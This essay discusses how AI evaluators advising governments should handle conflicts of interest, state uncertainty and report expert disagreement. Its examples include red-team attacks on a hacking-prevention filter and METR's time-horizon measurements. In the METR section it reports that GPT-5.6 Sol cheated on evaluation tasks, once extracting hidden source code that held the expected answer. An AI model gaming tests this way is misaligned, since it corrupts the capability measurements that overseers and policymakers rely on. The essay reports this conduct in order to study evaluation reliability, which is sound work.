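The ministry that consulted Joan Petrie, the invented evaluator, can work through the six responses. It wants to know whether models that pass a certain hacking test should need approval before release. Petrie owns shares in one affected developer, Fenwick, and relies on another, Marlow, for model access and computing credits.

| Response | What it would involve | Decision |
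|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure alone** | The ministry publishes the form and takes the advice | Enough for the spouse's $40,000 of chip shares. Not enough for Fenwick shares worth half the household's savings |
| **Balanced membership** | A second adviser, sceptical of compulsory approval, joins Petrie | Yes, because Petrie signed a letter supporting compulsory testing |
| **Recusal** | Petrie explains the test but gives no view on the approval rule | Yes, until the Fenwick shares are gone |
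| **Divestment** | Petrie sells the 3,000 Fenwick shares | Yes, if Fenwick consents |
| **Refusing funds** | Petrie gives up Marlow's credits but keeps the access | Yes, if the ministry will pay the $150,000 a year |
| **Exclusion** | The ministry finds somebody else | Only if another group can run the test equally well |

The letter favours regulation and the shares give Petrie a reason to oppose it, but the ministry can't assume that these interests cancel out, because it has no way of knowing which is stronger. The balance could also change with Fenwick's share price.

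Selling the shares will take time, and Fenwick may refuse. Petrie could then offer to give any future gain to charity, but that would solve only half of the problem. The shares are worth $160 each. If the price rose to $200, Petrie would give away $120,000 and be no better off than today. If an approval rule pushed the price down to $120, Petrie would still lose $120,000, and so would have a reason to advise against the rule. Irrevocably promising the shares themselves to charity would remove both incentives, but it would cost Petrie half of the household's savings, and a ministry can't reasonably demand that of an outside adviser.

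If Fenwick blocks the sale, the ministry should therefore keep Petrie as a technical witness. It should pay another group to repeat the tests on both companies' models, and ask someone without shares in either company whether models that pass should need approval.

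## Saying how sure one is

An honest adviser with no conflict of interest can still mislead a minister by describing a result badly. Suppose the ministry keeps Joan Petrie, the invented evaluator, as a technical witness and asks her about a filter Marlow built to stop its model from helping people break into computers. Petrie's group attacks the filter 200 times, and it blocks every attack. Petrie has a sentence or two to tell the minister what that means.

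### Two hundred blocked attacks

The clean run doesn't prove that the filter always works. If the filter missed a share *p* of such attacks, and each attack were independent of the others, the chance of blocking all 200 would be (1 − *p*)^200. Petrie can look for the value of *p* at which a clean run becomes a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − *p*)^200 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5 percent, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same answer. At that rate, 10,000 similar attempts would produce about 150 successful attacks. The true rate may be much lower, but Petrie's group would need roughly 3,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to 0.1 percent.

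Even 1.5 percent may be too optimistic. If the group wrote 20 attacks and reworded each one ten times, the results may amount to closer to 20 independent tests than 200, which would raise the bound to about 14 percent. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and at a failure rate of 1.5 percent, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once. The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test, so a technique that nobody on Petrie's team thought of might beat the filter every time.

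In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a theoretical reason for stating such limits. They prove that if a model can produce any possible text, then for some rules about what its output means or does, no filter can block everything forbidden and still pass everything allowed. They therefore recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary. Advisers also need to state the error rate, the pattern of use and the adversary.

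| Version | What Petrie tells the minister | What the minister learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad** | "Our tests show that the filter stops attacks." | A guarantee that the tests can't support |
| **Better** | "The filter blocked all 200 attacks we tried, though no filter is perfect." | The result, plus a caveat that is true of every filter and so gives no information about this one |
| **Good** | "The filter blocked all 200 attacks we tried. It could still let through as many as 150 in 10,000 attacks of that kind. We didn't test it against professional hackers, so we can't tell you how it would do against them." | The result, how bad the failure rate could be, and what nobody has checked |

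Real statements often resemble the second version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises one set of tests with "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The sentence is careful, but a minister who reads only that sentence can't tell how reassuring it should be, because that depends on how many people looked, for how long and with what skill.

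### The IPCC's calibrated language

Climate scientists have been telling governments how sure they are of their findings since 1990. In 2010 Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote a guidance note for IPCC authors that separates two things people usually conflate. It uses *confidence* for how good the basis for a finding is and *likelihood* for how probable an outcome is.

To judge confidence, a team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team then rates the agreement as low, medium or high, and combines the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the least. The note doesn't set levels for the combinations in between, so the team uses its own judgment. Confidence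 is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50 percent chance of being right.

The likelihood scale does use probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may add "extremely likely" (95–100 percent), "more likely than not" (over 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent). The ranges overlap, so an outcome described as "likely" could still have a 95 percent probability.

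The most useful rule in the note is that authors should assign a likelihood from the scale only if they have high or very high confidence in it. With lower confidence, they should report what they do know, such as the direction of a change or its size to within a factor of ten. The note also calls for a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter explaining how the authors reached each judgment. It warns that a group of experts tends to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that a 10 percent chance of dying sounds worse than a 90 percent chance of survival.

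The IPCC's 2021 report uses this scale. It estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet, likely by 2.5 to 4°C and very likely by 2 to 5°C. A government can plan for the narrower range and check that its plans would still work in the wider one. The Bank of England's fan charts similarly use shading to show the range of inflation rates it thinks possible.

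Petrie could follow the same rules. The evidence supports high confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1.5 percent of attacks like those in the test, provided the test attacks were varied enough to count as independent. Evidence about new kinds of attack is limited, so Petrie shouldn't give a likelihood for them. The scale doesn't prevent vague claims, though. The science academies' 2010 review of the IPCC criticized authors for attaching high confidence to statements too vague to test, and "AI could cause serious harm (high confidence)" would have the same fault.

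### How readers understand the words

Readers take the IPCC's probability terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intends. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed just over 200 people in Illinois sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Participants read "very likely" as well below 90 percent and "very unlikely" as well above 10 percent. Their existing views about climate change also affected their answers. Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions didn't solve the problem, but putting the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90 percent)", brought their readings closer to the intended ones. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern almost everywhere.

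Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people read a higher probability into the same phrase when the outcome was more severe, so "unlikely" may suggest a larger chance when it describes extinction than when it describes a software fault. Michael Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2012) found that people interpreted negative terms such as "unlikely" less consistently than positive ones. An adviser could avoid some of this inconsistency by saying that a filter is very likely to hold instead of very unlikely to fail.

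Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but professionals misread one another too. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, later asked the people who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

AI evaluators still rely on words like "unlikely" to say how sure they are. In November, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers any probability up to 33 percent. A government deciding whether to prepare for automated AI research would want to know whether METR meant 30 percent or 3, and METR could have added a rough range in brackets.

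### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advisers sometimes leave out the range because they fear looking unsure of themselves. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter tested whether this fear is justified in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (PNAS, 2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, the last on the BBC News website, they showed readers statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some readers saw only a figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some saw the figure with a verbal warning that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

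Readers noticed the uncertainty in both formats. The numerical range barely changed their trust in the figure or its source, while the verbal warning lowered trust more, but still only slightly. Many advisers assume the opposite when they soften a number with words. John Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also found in an international experiment that ranges had little effect on trust. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed 48 studies and found that stating error ranges did little harm and sometimes helped, whereas hearing that scientists disagreed tended to lower people's belief in a finding.

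Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) gave Americans a prediction of sea-level rise and found that adding a best and a worst case made people more willing to accept it. The gain disappeared when the scientists making the prediction also said that nobody could know the full extent of the damage because storms would add to it unpredictably. Petrie's good sentence makes a similar admission about professional hackers, so it may reassure the minister less than the 1.5 percent figure alone would. Petrie should include the admission anyway, because the decision may depend on those attackers.

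Leaving out the doubts can also damage trust if events go badly. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed people either a confident or a cautious announcement about a new vaccine, then told them it had turned out less effective than hoped. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among those who had read the confident version. All of these experiments lasted minutes, and none involved ministers, but a minister publicly embarrassed by a false guarantee is unlikely to be more forgiving.

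### The double ethical bind

Some scientists have thought that a good cause might justify leaving out a few doubts. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public the whole truth with all its caveats, but as human beings they also want to reduce a danger, and that requires media coverage. So, he said, they "have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

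Critics often left out that last sentence. In the American Physical Society's newsletter in 1996, the economist Julian Simon used the passage as evidence that environmental scientists exaggerated. He also attributed to Schneider another remark, about stretching the truth, that Schneider denied making. Simon's use of the quotation was unfair, but the passage does wrongly treat honesty and effectiveness as competing goals to be balanced. Advisers are effective mainly because policymakers assume they are honest. An adviser caught exaggerating has more to lose than an activist, because policymakers start to discount the adviser's next warning too.

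Schneider's later advice was better. He suggested using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing short statements with articles and articles with books, so that nobody has to fit every caveat into a sound bite. Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer (2014) similarly argue that scientists must always be honest but have to trade off other virtues, such as precision and relevance to the audience. One of their cases is the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, because scientists understood them too poorly to model. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Readers could likewise take Petrie's 1.5 percent as a worst case, although it doesn't account for untested attacks.

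The philosopher Stephen John (2018) argues that even complete openness can mislead people who have a false picture of how science works. After hackers published climate scientists' emails in 2009, many readers mistook ordinary blunt exchanges between researchers for fraud. John's point is a good reason to choose carefully which details to put first, but not a good reason for an adviser to withhold doubts from a minister, whose staff can ask what those doubts mean.

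In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they had expected the tools to speed them up. The slowdown was awkward for many METR researchers, who believed that AI was advancing fast and that the world was unprepared. In its notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) explains that it considered presenting the result as "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which was the statistically stronger finding and less likely to mislead people about AI in general. It put the slowdown in the chart's title instead, reasoning that its researchers could be wrong about the correct takeaway and that readers were entitled to the measured effect. It also added as much context as would fit in the title and subtitle, such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects, because it expected many people to see only the chart.

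### METR's time horizons

METR's most influential result is harder to state well. Its *time horizon* chart shows how long a task AI models can complete, measured in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, including advocacy by Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

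METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until this autumn, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value. METR then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for each agent:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

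Here *P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes. The constant α reflects the agent's ability, and β measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon, the task length at which *P* equals one half, is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Policymakers easily misread the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works on its own for two hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person two hours. The tasks are self-contained and can be checked by software, unlike most paid work. A 50 percent success rate also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

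The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. Two advisers could then truthfully tell a minister that the same model handles tasks of two and a half hours, using the 50 percent rate, or half an hour, using the 80 percent rate.

The uncertainty is also large. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Cotra (2026), who was also working at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of the estimates of how long those tasks take humans were guesses. Yet METR's chart shows the interval only when readers hover over the model's dot,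 as Understanding AI pointed out. In January 2026, METR had already increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A month later, even the interval was no longer informative. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

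| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The IPCC's distinction explains why a figure can come with a 95 percent interval and still deserve little confidence. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance in the results but not for the decision about what counts as solving a task. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A minister could use that conclusion, which was more honest than quoting 11.3 hours.

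The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the chart, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The individual horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth, but they find that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore means less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

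Even a sound trend on these tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

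### How the figures reach policymakers

Policy documents have dropped most of these qualifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the claim about half-hour coding tasks among the main developments. It fairly limits the claim to "some tasks", but gives no interval and does not say there how often an agent must succeed to do something "reliably". The half hour is probably a horizon at 80 percent. A reader who compared it with a 50 percent horizon of several hours in a newspaper would wrongly see a contradiction or a leap in ability.

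The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did better when it gave a range of four to seven months for the doubling time, because it attributed the range to one study and restricted it to "certain software tasks". But it then said that, if the rate continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, without mentioning that "complete" means succeeding half the time. A year earlier, METR had written in its notes that it regretted that many people took the original study to be about all tasks, and wished it had made the limits clearer in its blog post as well as in the paper.

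News reports can change what a number measures as well as how certain it is. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster AI capabilities were improving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the estimate as about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and AI itself probably responsible for most of the increase. Newsroom America reported that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. If AI accounted for just over half of the increase, its own contribution would be closer to 1.5. Readers couldn't check this against the data, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of its post, and an adviser who quotes the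 estimate should mention them too.

Neither of the two international assessments grades the certainty of its main findings as the IPCC does. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress until 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover nearly every outcome, so they don't help a finance ministry decide which to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues promise more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. On biological weapons, they report that companies added safeguards after tests "could not rule out" that models would help novices. That phrase is accurate, but it is consistent with a probability of either 1 percent or 60 percent.

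The UN panel's summary uses "may" and "will likely" without numbers. Its disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" that members need not endorse in every detail, which gives readers one level of agreement for the whole document. They can't tell that the finding on task length rests on a single study while the finding on AI adoption has a broader base. Many AI questions lack the data for a likelihood scale, but the confidence scale needs no probabilities. In its first comprehensive report in 2027, the panel could grade the evidence and agreement for each main finding. The IPCC's experience suggests that the panel should define each grade in the sentence that uses it.

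### Probabilities of catastrophe

Advisers have the most trouble saying how sure they are when a legislator asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, debated such risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and the debate did little to close the gap.

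Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argued in July 2024 that numbers like these are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered how somebody might justify a probability. An insurer can count car crashes among similar drivers, but no set of similar past events exists for extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the physics of orbits, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which they regard as guesswork that looks precise because it is expressed as a number.

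Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a good forecasting record on other questions doesn't carry over to rare or distant events. Forecasters prove their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two and whose outcomes aren't extremely rare. The usual scoring rules hardly distinguish a forecaster who says 1 percent from one who says 0.01 percent, since the event almost never happens either way. On the common Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the 1 percent forecast loses 0.0001 when nothing happens and the 0.01 percent forecast loses practically nothing. Yet the two forecasts could lead to enormously different policies. Their deeper, political objection is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which an expert's hunch doesn't provide.

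Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about forecasting, had defended such probabilities a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a number is a clear way to state a degree of belief, and that people who refuse to give one use words that hide the same guess. Kent's analysts, whose estimates ranged from 20 to 80 percent, support the point. Alexander also noted that good forecasters beat chance on one-off political events, which have no obvious reference class either. This is a sound reply to the claim that unique events can't have probabilities, but it doesn't show that anybody is skilled at estimating extinction risk.

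Decision theorists accept that the estimates are poor and give a different answer. A minister who declines to estimate a probability still has to decide, and any decision treats the risk as above or below some threshold for acting. Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill (2017) propose using the IPCC's two scales together. A decision-maker starts with a narrow range of probabilities, held with modest confidence. The higher the stakes, the more confidence the decision requires, and the wider the range has to be. For a low-cost reporting rule, the tournament's 0.38 to 3 percent might do. For a worldwide halt to AI development, a government would need to check that its choice holds up across a range wide enough to include both estimates near zero and estimates above 50 percent.

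A range can settle some decisions even when experts can't agree on a number. If a precaution would fully prevent the catastrophe, a minister who thinks the catastrophe more than about 260 times as bad as a needless precaution should take the precaution on either of the tournament's medians. One who thinks it less than about 32 times as bad should take the precaution on neither. Which median is right matters only for ratios between those two. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that extinction is so bad that people can make the ratio as large as they like, and so justify almost any restriction on almost no evidence. They are right to worry, so the precaution's downsides and its chance of working need as much scrutiny as the probability of catastrophe.

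The date when a forecast can be checked also matters. In a second study (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Even the most promising questions would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Forecasts about AI itself are easier to test, though their record so far is mixed. For example, the forecast about automated AI research that Daniel Kokotajlo gave the Senate can be checked by the end of 2028.

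An adviser asked for a probability of extinction should answer, because otherwise the legislator will use a number from someone less careful. The adviser should give a range, explain the reasons for it, and say plainly that it is a judgment, not a measurement. The estimate should never appear in the same sentence as a test result like Petrie's 1.5 percent, because listeners will give the guess some of the credibility of the test.

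## Reporting disagreement among experts

A legislator who hears one researcher's estimate of a risk will usually want to know whether others agree. Kokotajlo handled this well at the Senate hearing by calling the 50 percent figure a personal guess. An adviser who says "researchers expect" needs evidence of what researchers expect. Panels face a harder problem, because forty people can negotiate a text that none of them fully agrees with, and policymakers will still read it as the view of the field.

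Expert bodies have handled disagreement among their members in three main ways. Some negotiate until everyone accepts the text, some vote and publish the names, and some appoint a chair who decides the wording and takes responsibility for it.

### Negotiating a text that everyone accepts

The IPCC requires lead authors to identify disparate views that have significant scientific or technical support, and to give the arguments for them (IPCC, 2018). Governments then negotiate the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until the participating countries agree on it. The IPCC (2024) calls this "approval". It uses "acceptance" for the full chapters, which governments endorse as balanced without discussing each line. After acceptance, authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with the summary, apart from small corrections of language. If governments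 can't agree, the IPCC's governing principles require it to explain the differing views and record them on request (reproduced in US Environmental Protection Agency, 2016).

Government approval of the IPCC's summaries has a practical benefit, since a government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily dispute it in later climate negotiations. Experts disagree about how much the process harms the science. John Houghton, who once led the IPCC's work on physical climate science, maintained that governments had never changed a summary for political reasons, but social scientists have increasingly challenged such claims, according to *Governmental Approval*. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's section on the subject because each objected to text it found uncomfortable.

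Cuts on that scale seem to be unusual. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that researchers compared drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014 and found that large blocks of political material had been removed in only a handful of cases. Governments mostly ask for more words, and recent summaries grew by 17 to 53 percent during review and approval.

The scientists' own wish to agree may do more harm. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues, 2019) examines assessments of acid rain, the ozone hole and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It found no sign of fraud, but it did find that the scientists tended to underestimate how severe a threat was and how quickly it might develop.

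*Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, published in Scientific American, explains how seeking consensus can lead a panel to understate a risk. Suppose most members think the answer to a question lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, but not everyone accepts 100, so the panel reports 1 to 10. When experts prepared the IPCC's 2007 report, some thought the West Antarctic ice sheet might start to disintegrate soon, others expected this only in the distant future, and others thought the data too poor for any estimate. They all agreed that it would probably disintegrate in the long run if it didn't do so sooner, so they reported a distant risk. Scientists also expected to lose more credibility by overestimating a threat than by underestimating it.

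Wanting to look neutral can also affect which experts organisers invite. The organisers of some ozone assessments left out F. Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover the threat to the ozone layer and later shared a Nobel Prize for that work, because they feared his outspoken politics would make the results look biased.

Three cases can't establish that consensus always makes scientists too cautious. If most members of a panel thought a risk was large and a few thought it was close to zero, then by the same reasoning, seeking consensus would remove the low estimates. The climate scientist Judith Curry has criticised the IPCC from that side for years. In *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus* (2019), she noted that *Discerning Experts*, which she had not yet read, argued against seeking consensus, as she had long done. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommend treating consensus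 as something that may or may not emerge, and explaining substantive differences where it doesn't. Authors can also agree on a confidence rating instead of a claim, since those who doubt that a severe outcome will happen may still accept mentioning it with low confidence.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) aims to summarise the research priorities that AI researchers around the world agree on, so it leaves out disagreements by design. That is fine as long as nobody cites it as evidence that researchers don't disagree. But its conclusion also includes the contributors' belief that framing AI as a race between global powers serves no country's population. This is a judgment about international politics, and researchers who think such a race is unavoidable probably had little reason to contribute.

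### Voting by name

Central bankers can publish their disagreements without confusing anyone, because they only have to settle on a number. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each have one vote, and the Bank publishes how each of them voted along with the decision. The minutes used to explain each side's reasoning in a joint passage, but since November 2025 they have included a short statement from every member. This was one of several changes made after a review by Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

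The committee voted 5 to 4 that month to hold its interest rate at 4 percent. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, voted to hold, writing that he wanted to wait for more evidence on inflation. In December he voted for a cut, which passed 5 to 4. Readers of the November statements could tell which vote was most likely to change, and why. Even before the new format, the split in the committee's votes helped to predict later changes in the rate, as Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004.

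The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee names its dissenters in the statement it issues after each meeting and briefly says what each preferred. In December 2025 it cut its rate by a quarter of a point. One member dissented in favour of a larger cut and two in favour of no cut. The minutes, published three weeks later, attribute arguments to "some" or "several" participants without naming them. The Fed publishes full transcripts after about five years.

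Publishing experts' deliberations can discourage disagreement. In 1993 the Federal Reserve's rate-setters learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to challenge the chair's proposals in discussion. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that newer members prepared more thoroughly but conformed more. The European Central Bank doesn't publish individual votes, partly to protect the heads of national central banks from pressure at home.

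A scientific panel can publish its members' separate estimates of how likely an AI agent is to escape a test environment, since a vote can't establish that likelihood. It can vote when it has to make a decision, as the EU panel does on whether to send the AI Office an alert. The European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel's rules to cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. This saves time on routine business, but the panel shouldn't use it for scientific findings because it doesn't distinguish members who agree from those who haven't read the proposal.

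The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel use voting, on the grounds that AI raises a broader range of issues than scientific panels usually cover. An advisory council would have aimed for consensus on the annual report, but a two-thirds majority could have approved the report or amended its wording. Members could also have added dissenting footnotes. The footnotes were a good idea, but the power to amend is harder to defend, because the initiative wanted it to secure political support and it would have let a vote replace what the experts had written.

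### A chair who answers for the text

The governments behind the *International AI Safety Report* let its chair decide the wording when government-nominated experts can't agree. Under the original procedures, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair first tries to reach consensus. Experts who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

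Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Seoighe was concerned that the tone was excessively negative, and that policymakers might conclude that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. From this note of a few lines, readers learn who objected and why, and that the objection was to the tone, not to a particular finding. By contrast, readers learn very little from the contributors' joint statement that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

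Only the nominated experts were offered this option, not the people who wrote the text. The writers of the 2026 edition include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based policy, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policymakers to use. When such a mixed group agrees on something, policymakers have good reason to take it seriously, but they can't see where the writers disagreed.

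A chair's responsibility also has limits. Bengio and colleagues state that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, but that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor. The chair is therefore responsible for it much as an editor would be. A report also can't record the dissent of a government that doesn't take part. The United States is not among the countries that the 2026 edition lists as having nominated experts.

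| | Who settles the wording | What happens to a minority view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consensus text** (IPCC) | Authors, and governments line by line for the summary | Authors describe it in the chapters, but the summary may omit it | Can cut off extreme estimates |
| **Named vote** (Bank of England, Federal Reserve) | The majority | The bank publishes it with the member's name | Exposes members to pressure, and suits decisions better than findings |
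| **Responsible chair** (*International AI Safety Report*) | The chair | Nominated experts can add a note | Depends on the chair's fairness |

### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In the disclaimer to its July report, the panel claims a "broad consensus" that no member need fully endorse. It also affirms its members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous".

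The panel's disclaimer shows that members disagreed but not about what. Readers can't tell whether 39 of the 40 members supported a given finding or only 25, or whether those who objected to the passages on catastrophic risk found them too alarming or too mild. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to state what counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and describe competing views and the basis for each. They misquote the disclaimer as saying that no member endorses every point, which would mean that all 40 objected to something. Their complaint is still fair, because documenting disagreement is half of the panel's job.

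There is a good case for a single text, though. The members had less than four months between their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and publication on 1 July, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that they had to devise their own procedures while meeting mostly online. Forty sets of reservations would have made the report very hard to read. Policymakers often want one answer, which is why Britain's SAGE committee gave ministers an agreed view during the pandemic. Governments can also exploit open disagreement, as the Reagan administration did when it cited scientific uncertainty for years as a reason not to control acid rain. Named dissent could also be risky for members whose governments don't tolerate it.

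These are reasons to keep minority statements short, and sometimes anonymous, but they don't justify leaving them out. The panel's own list of evidence gaps is a good model. It reports that forecasts of AI's effect on economic productivity differ because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. A finance ministry can use that explanation to decide which assumptions to investigate. The panel could describe the disagreement over losing control of AI in the same way.

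Governments couldn't prevent the panel from publishing its disagreements. During the negotiations over the panel, a bloc of developing countries wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide it, but richer countries fiercely opposed the idea. UN offices don't review the findings either, so the panel alone is responsible if it omits its disagreements.

### Do prominent advisers speak for the field?

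A panel that reports its own disagreements may still have members whose views are unusual in the field. Well-known advisers such as Bengio and Hinton give a lot of weight to the possibility that AI will escape human control, but surveys suggest that many of their colleagues have other priorities.

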